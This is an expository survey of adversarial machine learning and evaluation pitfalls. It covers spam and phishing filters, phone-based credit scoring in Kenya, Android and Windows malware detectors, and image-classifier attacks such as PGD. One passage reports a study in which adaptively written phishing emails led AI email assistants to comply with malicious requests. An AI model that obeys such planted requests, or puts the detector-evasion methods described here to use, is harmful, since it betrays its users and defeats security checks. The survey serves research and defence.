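In practice, much depends on whether developers can retrain a filter before spammers find new words. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that they can, but measured neither time. Suppose a developer takes a week to collect labelled examples and retrain, and a spammer starts looking for new words only when the old ones fail, which takes a day. The filter would be open to attack seven days out of eight, or one day in eight if the times were reversed. A spammer who prepared the next list of words in advance could keep the filter open constantly, and one who sends millions of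 messages in an hour may not need a list to last a day.

Dalvi and colleagues simulated repeated rounds of attack and adaptation. In each round, the sender built a naive Bayes approximation of the current filter and attacked that approximation, and the filter then adapted. The filter's average payoff alternated between two values. When the sender used certain innocent words heavily, those words became signs of spam. The sender then dropped them, so they again appeared mainly in legitimate mail and could disguise spam by the next round. The adversary-aware filter still did better than ordinary naive Bayes in every round.

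Retraining can also harm legitimate mail, because people still use the words that spammers have added. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two tests in which common words in spam had this effect. The share of blocked messages that were legitimate rose from 16% to 33% in one test and from 6% to 16% in the other.

### Phishing filters in 2025 and 2026

Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in newer filters for phishing, in which a sender impersonates someone to obtain passwords or money. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, they trained several classifiers, including a logistic regression that represents each email by the average of numerical codes for its words. On the held-out test set, the logistic regression had 99.08% accuracy and caught 97% of the phishing emails. It caught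 86% of the phishing in later emails, which nobody had altered to fool it. The researchers then used a program that repeatedly changed individual characters in 498 of the later phishing emails to try to make the classifier give the wrong answer. The share of these emails it caught fell from 88% to 3%.

The drop from 97% to 86% is due to distribution shift without an adversary, while the drop from 88% to 3% is due to the attack. Even the 86% may be too high. The phishing came from two phishing archives and all the legitimate mail from one company, Enron, so the classifier may have learned partly to recognise Enron's mail. The attack was also conspicuous, altering about 30% of the words in the emails that got through. When the attack was limited to one character per word and a few words per email, the classifier still caught 81%.

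Kulal and colleagues defended against the attack by correcting the spelling before classification. With this step, a logistic regression trained on corrected text correctly classified 406 of the 431 emails that had fooled it. But the attack program had finished altering those emails before the spelling corrector was applied, so they were a static attack set for the combined system. An attacker who knew about the corrector could look for changes it leaves alone.

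When senders rewrite whole sentences, filters have no misspellings to correct. In *Systematizing Generation, Characteristics, and Defenses in LLM-Generated Phishing*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors on the same 1,600 phishing messages rewritten in three ways. Which messages the detectors caught depended significantly on the rewriting method. With the least restrictive method, the messages that the two best detectors missed were 36 to 38 percentage points less likely to mention a login or an account than the ones they caught. The senders' advantage here came from removing suspicious words, whereas the spammers of 2004 had added innocent ones.

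Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, tested six AI models acting as email assistants. They counted a phishing email as detected if the assistant reported, archived or ignored it, or unsubscribed. All six detected every phishing email in a sample from older public collections. Tan and colleagues then had another model write new emails, revising its instructions according to how each assistant responded. The assistants missed 51 of 180 new emails, and in 21 cases they complied with the malicious request.

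Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did about as well as before, but the other four did much worse. To check whether new wording alone was responsible, Tan and colleagues also tested emails from the same writer before any revision. On their susceptibility scale, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), Qwen3.7-Plus scored 0.12 on the unrevised emails and 0.95 on the ones adapted to it. Each assistant was tested on only about 30 phishing emails, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

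## Phone-based scoring in Kenya: people paid to change their score

In the spam game, Dalvi and colleagues chose the sender's costs themselves. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured such costs by paying people in Nairobi to change how they used their phones. Earlier work on strategic classification, in which people change their behaviour to get a better decision from a classifier, was mostly theoretical. For example, Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters proved in 2016 that designing a near-optimal classifier for this setting is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently.

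The experiment imitated digital credit, in which a lender decides whether to make a small loan based on how the applicant uses a phone. At the time, about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Borrowers have a reason to learn which phone habits the lender rewards. One con artist spent several months studying a lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

### The experiment

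Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they gave people money instead. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners, who installed an app that recorded their phone use, including when they called and texted, which apps they used and how they charged their phones. The researchers computed over 1,000 measures of behaviour from these records. A survey at enrolment supplied most of the labels, such as income, marital status and whether the person scored above the median on a reasoning test.

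In baseline weeks, participants received the same payment however they used their phones. In other weeks, the app paid each participant for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every call received. In the last weeks of the study, it offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to people whose phone use looked like that of a high earner, for example, and the payment rose steadily with the predicted score. A lender would turn the same score into a classifier by approving everyone above a threshold.

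The experiment randomly varied which target each participant faced and how much the app disclosed. Some participants learned only the target and the reward. Others also saw the formula, with the payment for each call or text, and could move sliders to see what different behaviour would earn.

### Why old behaviour is the wrong test

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, distinguishes x(0), what a person does when no reward depends on it, from x(ŷ), what the same person does when facing a rule ŷ. The rule is trained on x(0), but the data it is applied to in use contain x(ŷ). A held-out test set from the baseline weeks is another sample of x(0), so it cannot show how x(ŷ) differs from x(0).

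Suppose a rule pays β for each call, and changing the number of calls by Δ costs the caller ½cΔ² in money and trouble. The caller's net gain is βΔ − ½cΔ², which is largest when Δ = β/c. With several behaviours, β becomes a list of weights and c a matrix C, and the result is

x(ŷ) = x(0) + C⁻¹β.

People therefore change a behaviour more when the rule gives it more weight and when it is easier to change. For a single behaviour, the score rises by β × β/c, or β²/c, so doubling the weight quadruples the rise.

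In an invented example, Amina earns more than Brian, and the right weekly payments are 400 shillings for her and 340 for him. With no incentive to change their behavior, she makes 30 calls a week and he makes 24. For those numbers of calls, a rule that pays 100 shillings plus 10 per call gives each of them the right amount.

Now suppose both people learn the rule. If c is 1 for each of them, each makes 10 extra calls, and the rule overpays each by 100 shillings. Reducing the fixed payment (the intercept) from 100 to zero corrects both payments. It doesn't change how many calls they make, because the fixed payment doesn't depend on calls. The rule then predicts as well as it did before they learned it, although both have wasted effort on the extra calls.

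Suppose instead that Brian can game the rule twice as easily, so that his c is 0.5. He makes 20 extra calls, for a total of 44, and now scores higher than Amina, who makes 40. Changing the fixed payment moves both scores by the same amount, so it cannot raise Amina's score above Brian's.

A smaller weight of 3 shillings a call puts Amina ahead by 9 shillings, because she makes 33 calls and Brian makes 30. Her lead should be 60 shillings, but no other weight brings it closer to that. The table gives the error in each person's payment, in shillings, using the best fixed payment for each case.

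| Payment per call | Error on old behaviour | Error after people respond |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | 21 | 25.5 |
| 0 | 30 | 30 |

In use, the rule that fits the old data perfectly does worse than one that ignores calls, and the rule with the smaller weight does best even though it fits the old data badly.

A developer also has to keep the smaller weight after people respond to it. Frankel and Kartik point out in *Improving Information* that the best fit to the new data would put more weight on behaviour again. Amina and Brian are now only three calls apart, so a developer who retrained on their new behaviour would pay 20 shillings per call and cause far more gaming.

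### Goodhart's law and a case where gaming helps

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The example suggests that this depends on how easily each person can game the measure. Calls remained a good measure of income when both people could game equally well, but not when the lower earner could game more easily.

If higher earners can game the score more easily, their response can even carry useful information. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) simulated gaming that was easier or harder for the people who should receive more. When those people found gaming easier, the squared error of an ordinary linear rule fell from 24.6 to 20.5 once people responded, and a rule that anticipated the response had an error of 10.4. When they found gaming harder, the ordinary rule's error rose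 to 80.1, and the anticipating rule's was 29.5.

The anticipating rule had an advantage in these simulations because its training data included how hard gaming truly was for each person. In Kenya, the researchers could only roughly judge who gamed easily, based on whether participants described their technical skills as advanced.

### What it cost people to change

To estimate C, Björkegren and colleagues compared behaviour in the single-behaviour and baseline weeks. Each extra cent per text raised the number of texts sent by about 25 a week, though the standard error was 16. Each extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only about 0.5. Responses grew roughly in proportion to the payment, as quadratic costs imply, but people responded less to penalties than to rewards.

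In the final estimates, sending 10 more or fewer texts a week costs a typical participant about 2 cents, while making 10 more or fewer calls costs about 24 cents. Incoming calls and texts were harder to change than outgoing ones. Day-to-day variation in texting was much harder to change than the number of texts.

People also differed in how easily they could game the score. Those who reported advanced technical skills found it about 9% easier on average. When the researchers also counted differences that the survey did not explain, a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change behaviour twice as easily as a person at the 10th. In the 2020 version of the paper, the ratio was 2.5. Either ratio is enough to reverse the ranking of two people whose natural behaviour is similar, as with Amina and Brian.

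### A rule that expects a response

The standard rules came from LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights and drops weak predictors. It chooses a fixed payment α and weights β to make the average of

(y − α − β·x(0))²

as small as possible, apart from the penalty, where y is the right payment. The manipulation-aware rules used the same penalty but replaced old behaviour with predicted behaviour:

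(y − α − β·[x(0) + C⁻¹β])².

The weights now appear twice, because changing them also changes what people do. Since nobody knows how easily a new applicant can change their behavior, the calculation averages over the range of gaming ability estimated in the experiment.

For income, the standard rule paid 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The manipulation-aware rule reduced the payment for calls to 0.54 cents and the deduction for texts sent to 0.11 cents. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which the estimates showed were harder to change.

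### What happened when people saw the rule

The researchers measured error as the difference between what a person was paid under a rule and what they should have been paid given their true characteristics. The table gives the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared difference) in dollars, pooled over all the targets.

| Condition | Standard rules | Manipulation-aware rules |
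|---|---|---|
| Baseline data | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Predicted by the cost model if disclosed | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| In use, formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| In use, formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

A developer with only the baseline data would have chosen the standard rules. But once participants could see the formula, the error of those rules was 51 cents larger than the alternative's, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021).

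Disclosure raised the standard rules' error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. Björkegren and colleagues report that if the developer also switches to manipulation-aware rules, the error after disclosure is 9.3% higher than that of the hidden standard rules. The 2020 version of the paper put this increase at about 8%. The manipulation-aware rules' own error was $3.71 when hidden and rose by about 11% when disclosed.

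Participants who could not see the formula mostly failed to game it. Across all the final rules, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4% when the formula was disclosed. Secrecy worked fairly well over these few weeks, although participants had much less time, and much less money at stake, than the con artist with 30 SIM cards. Secrecy also prevents applicants from learning how lenders judge them, which European data protection law gives them some right to know.

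The cost model was better at choosing rules than at forecasting errors. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rules, far above the actual $4.64, so people gamed those rules much less than expected. For the manipulation-aware rules, the forecast was only 11 cents too low. In the appendix, Björkegren and colleagues suggest the method works by avoiding rules that are easy to game, which may not require precise cost estimates.

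Cheaper methods might therefore achieve part of this improvement. One is to restrict LASSO to the half of the behaviours that are hardest to change. In simulations based on the estimated costs, this achieved about 96% of the improvement for the income rule, but made the rule for reasoning scores slightly worse than the standard one. Another is to ask people how much they think others would change their behaviour for money. Rules based on 171 people's guesses achieved about 80% of the improvement for income and none for reasoning scores.

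### How much weight the figures can bear

Phone use predicted some of the targets poorly even before anyone tried to change their score. In the 2020 version, three-variable rules tested on held-out participants explained 1.8% of the variation in income and 0.44% of the variation in reasoning scores (cross-validated R²). The income rule's error was only about 1% smaller than the error from predicting the average income for everyone.

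There was little accuracy to lose in such cases, and the results for income alone are inconclusive. The standard rule for predicting income had an error of $3.55 when hidden and $3.68 when disclosed. The disclosed manipulation-aware rule did 19 cents better, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.495). Most of the pooled effect probably came from targets that were themselves measures of phone use, such as the number of texts a person sent in the first week. Phone data predict these targets much better, so the rules can put larger weights on phone behavior, which makes gaming more rewarding.

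The choice of targets may also have made the gap look larger than usual. Björkegren and colleagues preferred targets for which the standard and manipulation-aware rules differed noticeably, a criterion not in their original plan. They acknowledge that this tends to select rules more sensitive to manipulation.

They also checked for a possible form of leakage. Some participants who faced the final rules had earlier been paid to change the same behaviours, and their responses had helped to set the cost estimates. Without these participants, the manipulation-aware rules still did better than the standard rules under disclosure, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68. The standard rules' error with the formula hidden rose to $5.12, higher than with it disclosed, though that estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 45 cents. Because the 23% loss of accuracy from disclosure does not appear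 in this sample, the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the advantage of the manipulation-aware rules.

Each rule was linear and used at most three behaviours, partly so that participants could read it on a small screen. Many lenders use much more complicated rules, which might be harder to game because people would not understand them, or easier because they offer more ways to raise the score.

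Payments under the disclosed rules averaged $3 to $4 a week, close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time ($4.80). They could not exceed about $10. Someone who could borrow hundreds of dollars and never repay would have reason to spend far more on changing their behaviour than these participants did.

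## Malware detectors: time order, class ratios and evasive files

The participants in Kenya changed their behaviour once they saw the rule, and malware authors also change their programs to get past detectors. But a detector's test score can be far too high even before malware authors respond to it, because of how researchers collect and split the files.

### Two biases in Android tests

By 2018, some published detectors of Android malware had F1 scores as high as 0.99. The F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that are real malware, with recall, the share of malware that sets off an alarm. It equals

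2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only if both are high. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that two kinds of bias in the tests had inflated these scores.

Temporal bias arises when a detector trains on files newer than the ones it is tested on. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split puts members of almost every family into the training set, even families that appeared only at the end of the period. In use, a detector must classify files from families that did not exist when its developer trained it. Spatial bias arises when malware makes up an unrealistic share of the test files.

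To measure both effects, Pendlebury and colleagues took 129,728 apps dated 2014 to 2016 from AndroZoo, a public archive. Their labels came from VirusTotal, which scans each file with dozens of antivirus products. They counted an app as harmless if no product flagged it and as malware if at least four did. They then re-tested two well-known detectors. DREBIN adds up weights for features such as the web addresses in an app's code, much as a linear spam filter does for words. MaMaDroid looks at which functions in an app call which others. For the random splits, the researchers divided the apps into ten parts and tested each detector on each part after training it on the other nine. The table gives the F1 scores when the training and test sets contain the same share of malware.

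| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Random split, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015–16, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |

MaMaDroid's published score of up to 0.99 was measured on a collection that was 86% malware. The score fell to 0.83 with a realistic share of malware, and to 0.32 when the training apps predated the test apps.

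A high share of malware in the test set can almost completely hide a detector's failure. If 90% of the test apps are malware, a program that labels every app malware has perfect recall and 90% precision, for an F1 of 0.95. With 90% malware and the apps in time order, DREBIN had an F1 of 0.94.

### Three constraints and a score over time

Pendlebury and colleagues propose three constraints on a sound test:

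- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- Within each test period, the malicious and harmless files must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can separate them by the Android functions that existed when their authors wrote them. Mismatched dates gave MaMaDroid a score of 0.65 instead of 0.32.
- The share of malware in the test must be close to the share in use. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and the researchers settled on 10%. A developer can still choose any share for the training data.

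They also wanted a single number for how well a detector lasts. Suppose a test runs for N months and f(k) is the detector's score in month k, usually its F1. The area under time, or AUT, is

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1.

AUT averages the scores of each pair of neighbouring months, then averages the results. A detector that scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months would have an AUT of (0.8 + 0.6) / 2, or 0.7. A detector that never made a mistake would have an AUT of 1.

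Over 24 months, the AUT was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used DREBIN's features. A developer relying on the original papers would have chosen MaMaDroid, which did worst by far. Although the average doesn't show it, DREBIN beat the neural network for the first few months, so it might suit a developer who plans to retrain often.

DREBIN's score of 0.91 from the random split would be a fair estimate if malware never changed. Some of the change between 2014 and 2016 probably came from malware writers trying to evade the detectors then in use, but there is no sign that any of them targeted the researchers' copy of DREBIN. The lower score of 0.58 therefore reflects ordinary change and attacks on other products, but not an attack on DREBIN itself.

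### Longer tests and other file types

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, repeated the experiment with 259,230 apps, training on apps from 2014 and testing on those from the next four years. With random splits, DREBIN had an F1 of 0.85 and the neural network, DeepDrebin, had 0.84. Over the 48 test months, their AUTs were 0.50 and 0.49. The table shows the AUT for each year.

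| Year after training | DREBIN | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Third | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Fourth | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The neural network was ahead only in the second year, so the earlier finding that it aged better does not hold over the longer period.

Detectors for other kinds of file declined less. A detector for Windows programs had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDFs had an AUT of 0.97 over ten weeks. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android, but add that ten weeks may be too short to show much decline.

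Retraining every month on all the new apps raised the 48-month AUT to 0.79 for DREBIN and 0.82 for DeepDrebin. But this required labels for 201,490 apps, or about 138 a day for four years, and Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label only 80 files a day by hand. Labeling only the 1% of each month's apps that the detector classified with the least confidence took 1,993 labels and achieved nearly half of the improvement, with AUTs of 0.63 and 0.65.

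Even a test that meets all three constraints can give a misleading score. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, compared two Android datasets that meet them, APIGraph and Transcendent, over the same years. All five detectors they tried scored consistently higher on APIGraph. One possible reason is that APIGraph counts an app as malware only if 15 antivirus products flag it, whereas Transcendent requires four, so APIGraph's malware may be easier to recognise. APIGraph also took its harmless apps and its malware from different places, so a detector could score well by learning to tell the sources apart.

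The dates can be unreliable too. Transcendent uses a date stored inside each app, which a malware author can easily change. Old malware also keeps reappearing. When Chow and colleagues drew new samples for the same years by Transcendent's rules, the mix of malware families depended on whether they used the archive as it stood in 2019 or in 2025. They recommend using the date an app appeared in a market. Of the published Android datasets they surveyed, 95% broke at least three of their recommendations.

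### When most alarms are false

The share of malware affects more than the F1 score. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, trained a detector that caught 94.48% of malicious files with a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it flagged 1% of harmless files. Neither rate depends on how common malware is, but precision does. If π is the share of malware, d the detection rate and a the false positive rate, then

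precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a).

The table applies this formula to a million files.

| Share of malware | Malicious files caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 472,400 | 5,000 | 99% |
| One in ten | 94,480 | 9,000 | 91% |
| One in a thousand | 945 | 9,990 | 9% |

Half of the files in EMBER2024's test set are malware. Suppose a detector catches nearly all malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless files. A developer who looked only at its precision on that set would expect almost every alarm to be real. At a company where one file in a thousand is malicious, staff would investigate about ten false alarms for each real one. Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy.

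Accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. When one file in a thousand is malicious, the detector classifies about 99% of files correctly, which is less than the 99.9% a program would get by never raising an alarm. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095% for half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate. Joyce and colleagues note that many uses require a rate below 0.1%. A stricter threshold would achieve that, but the detector would miss more malware.

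The right share of malware in a test set depends on where the detector will run. Malware is a minority of Android apps, but Pendlebury and colleagues cite a study of desktop software downloads in which most of the download addresses were malicious. Attackers can also change the share by sending more files.

### Snooping and other pitfalls

Temporal bias is one form of data snooping, the term *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) uses for training a model with information that would not be available in practice. The study checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), a shorter version of the study, gives the share of papers in which each pitfall was fully present.

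| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem | 60% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information unavailable in practice | 57% |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tests the system in realistic conditions or discusses its practical limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate measures | The score ignores needs such as few false alarms | 33% |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns shortcuts | 20% |
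| Inappropriate baseline | The paper lacks a comparison with simpler or existing methods | 20% |
| Inappropriate threat model | The paper ignores attacks on the model itself | 17% |
| Label inaccuracy | The labels are wrong or unstable | 10% |
| Biased parameters | The final settings depend on the test set | 10% |
| Base-rate fallacy | The authors overlook how rare attacks are | 10% |

Arp and colleagues distinguish three types of snooping. One is test snooping, which means using the test set before the final evaluation. It can happen by accident, for example when a researcher selects the most useful features from the whole collection before splitting it into training and test sets.

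Temporal snooping means ignoring the order of events. It includes training on files newer than the test files, and also relying on a well-known old dataset. Researchers have already published what distinguishes the malware in such a dataset, so a new method may benefit from knowledge of the test files that nobody would have about next year's malware.

Selective snooping means cleaning the data with information that a detector in use would not have. One example is removing apps that only a few antivirus products flag. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury and colleagues left out apps with one to three flags, about 13% of the archive, because the correct labels for these apps are uncertain. But a detector in use has to classify them too. *TESSERACT* was one of the 30 papers in the review, and the two studies share three authors.

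Some type of snooping was at least partly present in 22 of the 30 papers (73%). Arp and colleagues did not report separate figures for the three types. They chose the papers as representative examples, not at random, so the percentages are only a rough guide to security research as a whole. But they gave each paper the benefit of the doubt when its text was unclear.

These percentages don't show how much each pitfall inflated the scores, so Arp and colleagues also re-ran some experiments. In one, they trained and tested DREBIN on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets. When they replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 from Google Play, recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, so DREBIN missed about four times as much malware. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless. The address play.google.com was one of the five features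 that counted most towards a "harmless" verdict, so DREBIN had partly learned to recognise the market an app came from.

### Files that every antivirus product first missed

Removing leakage gives a better estimate of how a detector performs on ordinary malware. EMBER2024 also tests harder cases. It contains about 3.2 million files in six formats, most of them Windows programs. The training files first reached VirusTotal during the 52 weeks from September 2023, and the 606,000 test files arrived in the following 12 weeks. Each week has equal numbers of malicious and harmless files.

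A separate "challenge set" contains 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged at first. When VirusTotal scanned them again at least 30 days later, five or more products flagged each file. Because this set contains only malware, Joyce and colleagues combined it with the 303,000 harmless files from the ordinary test set. They separately combined the same harmless files with 2,709 malicious files from 75 families that appear in the test set but not in the training set.

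| Malware in the test | Share of test files | ROC AUC | Precision-recall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 50% | 0.9969 | 0.9971 |
| New families | 0.9% | not given | 0.8992 |
| Challenge set | 2.0% | 0.9542 | 0.5722 |

The ROC AUC is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one. It does not depend on how common malware is, so its fall on the challenge set shows that those files are harder to tell from harmless ones. The detector put 0.3% of malicious-harmless pairs in the wrong order on the ordinary test set and 4.6% on the challenge set, about 15 times as many. (Another passage in the paper gives an AUC of 0.9949 for the ordinary test set, which would make the first figure about 0.5%.)

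The precision-recall AUC is roughly the detector's average precision as its threshold falls far enough to catch all the malware. Random guessing gives a value equal to the share of malware, which is 0.5 on the ordinary test set and 0.02 on the challenge test. Some of the drop in AUC from 0.9971 to 0.5722 would therefore have occurred even if the challenge files were no harder to detect. For example, a detector that catches 94.48% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of benign files has a precision of 99% when malware makes up 50% of the files, but 66% when it makes up 2%.

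Joyce and colleagues also trained separate detectors for PDF documents and 64-bit Windows programs, and the results show how much the rarity of malware affects precision-recall AUC. On the challenge files, the PDF detector had a lower ROC AUC than the Windows detector (0.9066 against 0.9503) but a higher precision-recall AUC (0.7841 against 0.4651). Malware made up about 12% of the PDF test and only 1.3% of the Windows one.

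But rarity cannot explain the whole drop. The detector scored 0.8992 on malware from new families, even though that malware was less than half as common in its test set as the challenge files were in theirs. The detector had much more trouble with files that antivirus products had at first missed than with files from families it had never seen.

The dates in the challenge test do not meet TESSERACT's constraints. The malicious files come from all 64 weeks and the harmless ones only from the last 12, so the detector had trained on files newer than many of the challenge files. That probably made the test easier. The mismatch between malicious and harmless dates could have helped or hurt the detector. Such a mismatch raised the scores of both detectors in the first TESSERACT study, but in the extended version it lowered DREBIN's F1 from 0.47 to 0.30.

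The challenge set also leaves out the best-hidden malware, because EMBER2024 could count a malicious file as harmless if every product still missed it at the later scan. Joyce and colleagues discarded files whose status was unclear, much as Pendlebury and colleagues had done.

More importantly, the challenge files got past other companies' products, some perhaps only because they were new, but nobody built them to evade this detector. The challenge set is therefore a static attack set. The score of 0.5722 shows that the detector shares some of those products' weaknesses, but not how it would perform against a malware author who could test files on it and revise them.

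### Files generated to evade a detector

Several studies from 2026 came closer to such a test by using programs that automatically alter malware until a chosen detector misses it. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) applied five of these programs to two collections of Windows malware and measured success mainly against a detector trained on the 2018 edition of EMBER. Of the files this detector had originally caught, 98.35% in one collection and 92.20% in the other evaded it after alteration.

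These rates are for the best result from up to six attempts on each file, since one program ran in two versions. The detector also caught only 42.1% of the unaltered files in the first collection and 73.4% in the second. Košťál and Jureček did not check whether the altered files still worked, so the share of working malware that evaded the detector could be lower.

The newer EMBER2024 detector caught 97.6% of the unaltered files in the first collection and was much harder to evade, as were most leading antivirus products. A failed attack may just have been weak, and results can depend heavily on the program used to generate the attack. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) reports results for 11 versions of one generator. The version with every type of change enabled evaded the target detector 67.74% of the time, while another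 version never succeeded.

*Phantomware* (2026) proves that no generator can guarantee success against every detector, because some detectors flag every working variant of certain files. The simplest example is a detector that flags everything.

Košťál and Jureček also trained a new detector on each of their two collections. The detectors had F1 scores of 0.996 and 0.987 on held-out files but missed 26.1% and 72.9% of the altered files, even though the programs that altered them had not targeted these detectors. The detector with the higher score caught only 27.5% of the malware in the other collection, which suggests that its training data were too narrow. The researchers could not test in time order because they had no discovery dates for the files.

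Adding altered files to the training data generally reduced the number of misses if they were labelled correctly, but increased it if they were mislabelled. When altered files mislabelled as harmless made up 0.5% of the first detector's training data, the share of altered files it missed rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. Its F1 score on the held-out test set was still 0.996.

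## Image classifiers: defences attacked again by people who knew how they worked

Arp and colleagues list looking at the test set before the final evaluation as a pitfall of security research. Image researchers did this widely for about ten years. They tuned models on the test images of CIFAR-10 and of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs from the web, and published the versions that scored best. If reusing a test set makes its scores unreliable, scores on these two should have become unreliable long ago.

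In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested existing classifiers on 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They collected the images from the same sources as the original test sets and followed the original labelling instructions. Every model did worse on the new images than on the original ones, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

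With this many images, the drops are too large to be due to chance. Years of tuning may have fitted the models to the old test images, or the new images may be slightly harder. Tuning should have inflated the scores of the recent, accurate models most, because they followed the most adjustments. But the best CIFAR-10 model lost only 2.9 points (from 98.4% to 95.5%), while a simple method that predates modern networks lost 12.5 (from 85.6% to 73.1%). The ranking of the models barely changed. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of the new images they had gathered for ImageNet, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level.

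These test sets therefore still show which model does better on ordinary pictures of this kind. The exact scores are less dependable, because many changed by around ten percentage points when people selected the images slightly differently.

Many published scores for accuracy under attack turned out to be unreliable. From 2017 on, researchers used knowledge of how high-scoring defences worked to attack them again, and reduced many of the scores to nearly zero.

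### How an attack on an image works

An attacker on CIFAR-10 usually starts from a test image and may change each pixel value by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps, a limit written ε = 8/255. People hardly notice such changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), and each can take up to 17 settings within the limit. That allows up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ different images, far too many to try.

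The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), searches among them with a gradient, much like the search that found errors on the two spheres. It uses a loss, a number that rises as the model gives the correct label less probability. The attack program works as follows:

1. It starts from a random image within the limit.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel value whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss.
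3. It moves every value by one small step, such as 2/255, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value has passed the limit, it moves that value back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, often hundreds of times, and succeeds if the model gives a wrong label.

In symbols, each round computes

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y))),

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient, y the correct label and α the size of the step. If a pixel value was 100 in the original image, it has to stay between 92 and 108, so a step from 107 to 109 ends at 108.

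A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still labels correctly under attack. If the attack always found an error where one existed, robust accuracy would equal 1 minus the worst-case risk on those images. Real attacks miss some errors, so the measured figure can be too high but not too low.

PGD needs white-box access, because computing the gradient requires the model's design and weights. A black-box attacker, who sees only the model's outputs, can estimate the gradient by comparing the model's scores on many slightly different images. The attacker can also try a transfer attack, which means training a similar model, attacking that one, and hoping that the same images fool the target. A white-box attacker can do all of this too, so if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, something is wrong with the white-box attack.

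### Three rounds of broken defences

Some early defences tried to recognise attacked images and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors. They rebuilt one designed by Grosse and colleagues and trained it on attacked images of handwritten digits. It caught 98.5% of the attacked images in a held-out test set made with the same program. They then ran that program against the model with the detector built in, and every attack succeeded. The changes to the images were only about 10% larger than without the detector.

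Hiding the detector's weights did not help much. Carlini and Wagner trained a copy of the defended model on different data and attacked the copy, and 98% of the attacks also worked on the original. The attacks had to change the images more than twice as much as the white-box attack did, but a model with no detector required changes nearly as large.

Another detector scored well on the MNIST digits because of leakage. Pixels at the edge of these images are almost always exactly zero, and the detector picked up the slight changes that attack programs made to them. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such empty border, the same method found no difference between attacked and ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner also got past the detector on MNIST by avoiding the kinds of change it detected. They defeated all ten detectors, though they had to make larger changes to the digits to defeat a few of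 them.

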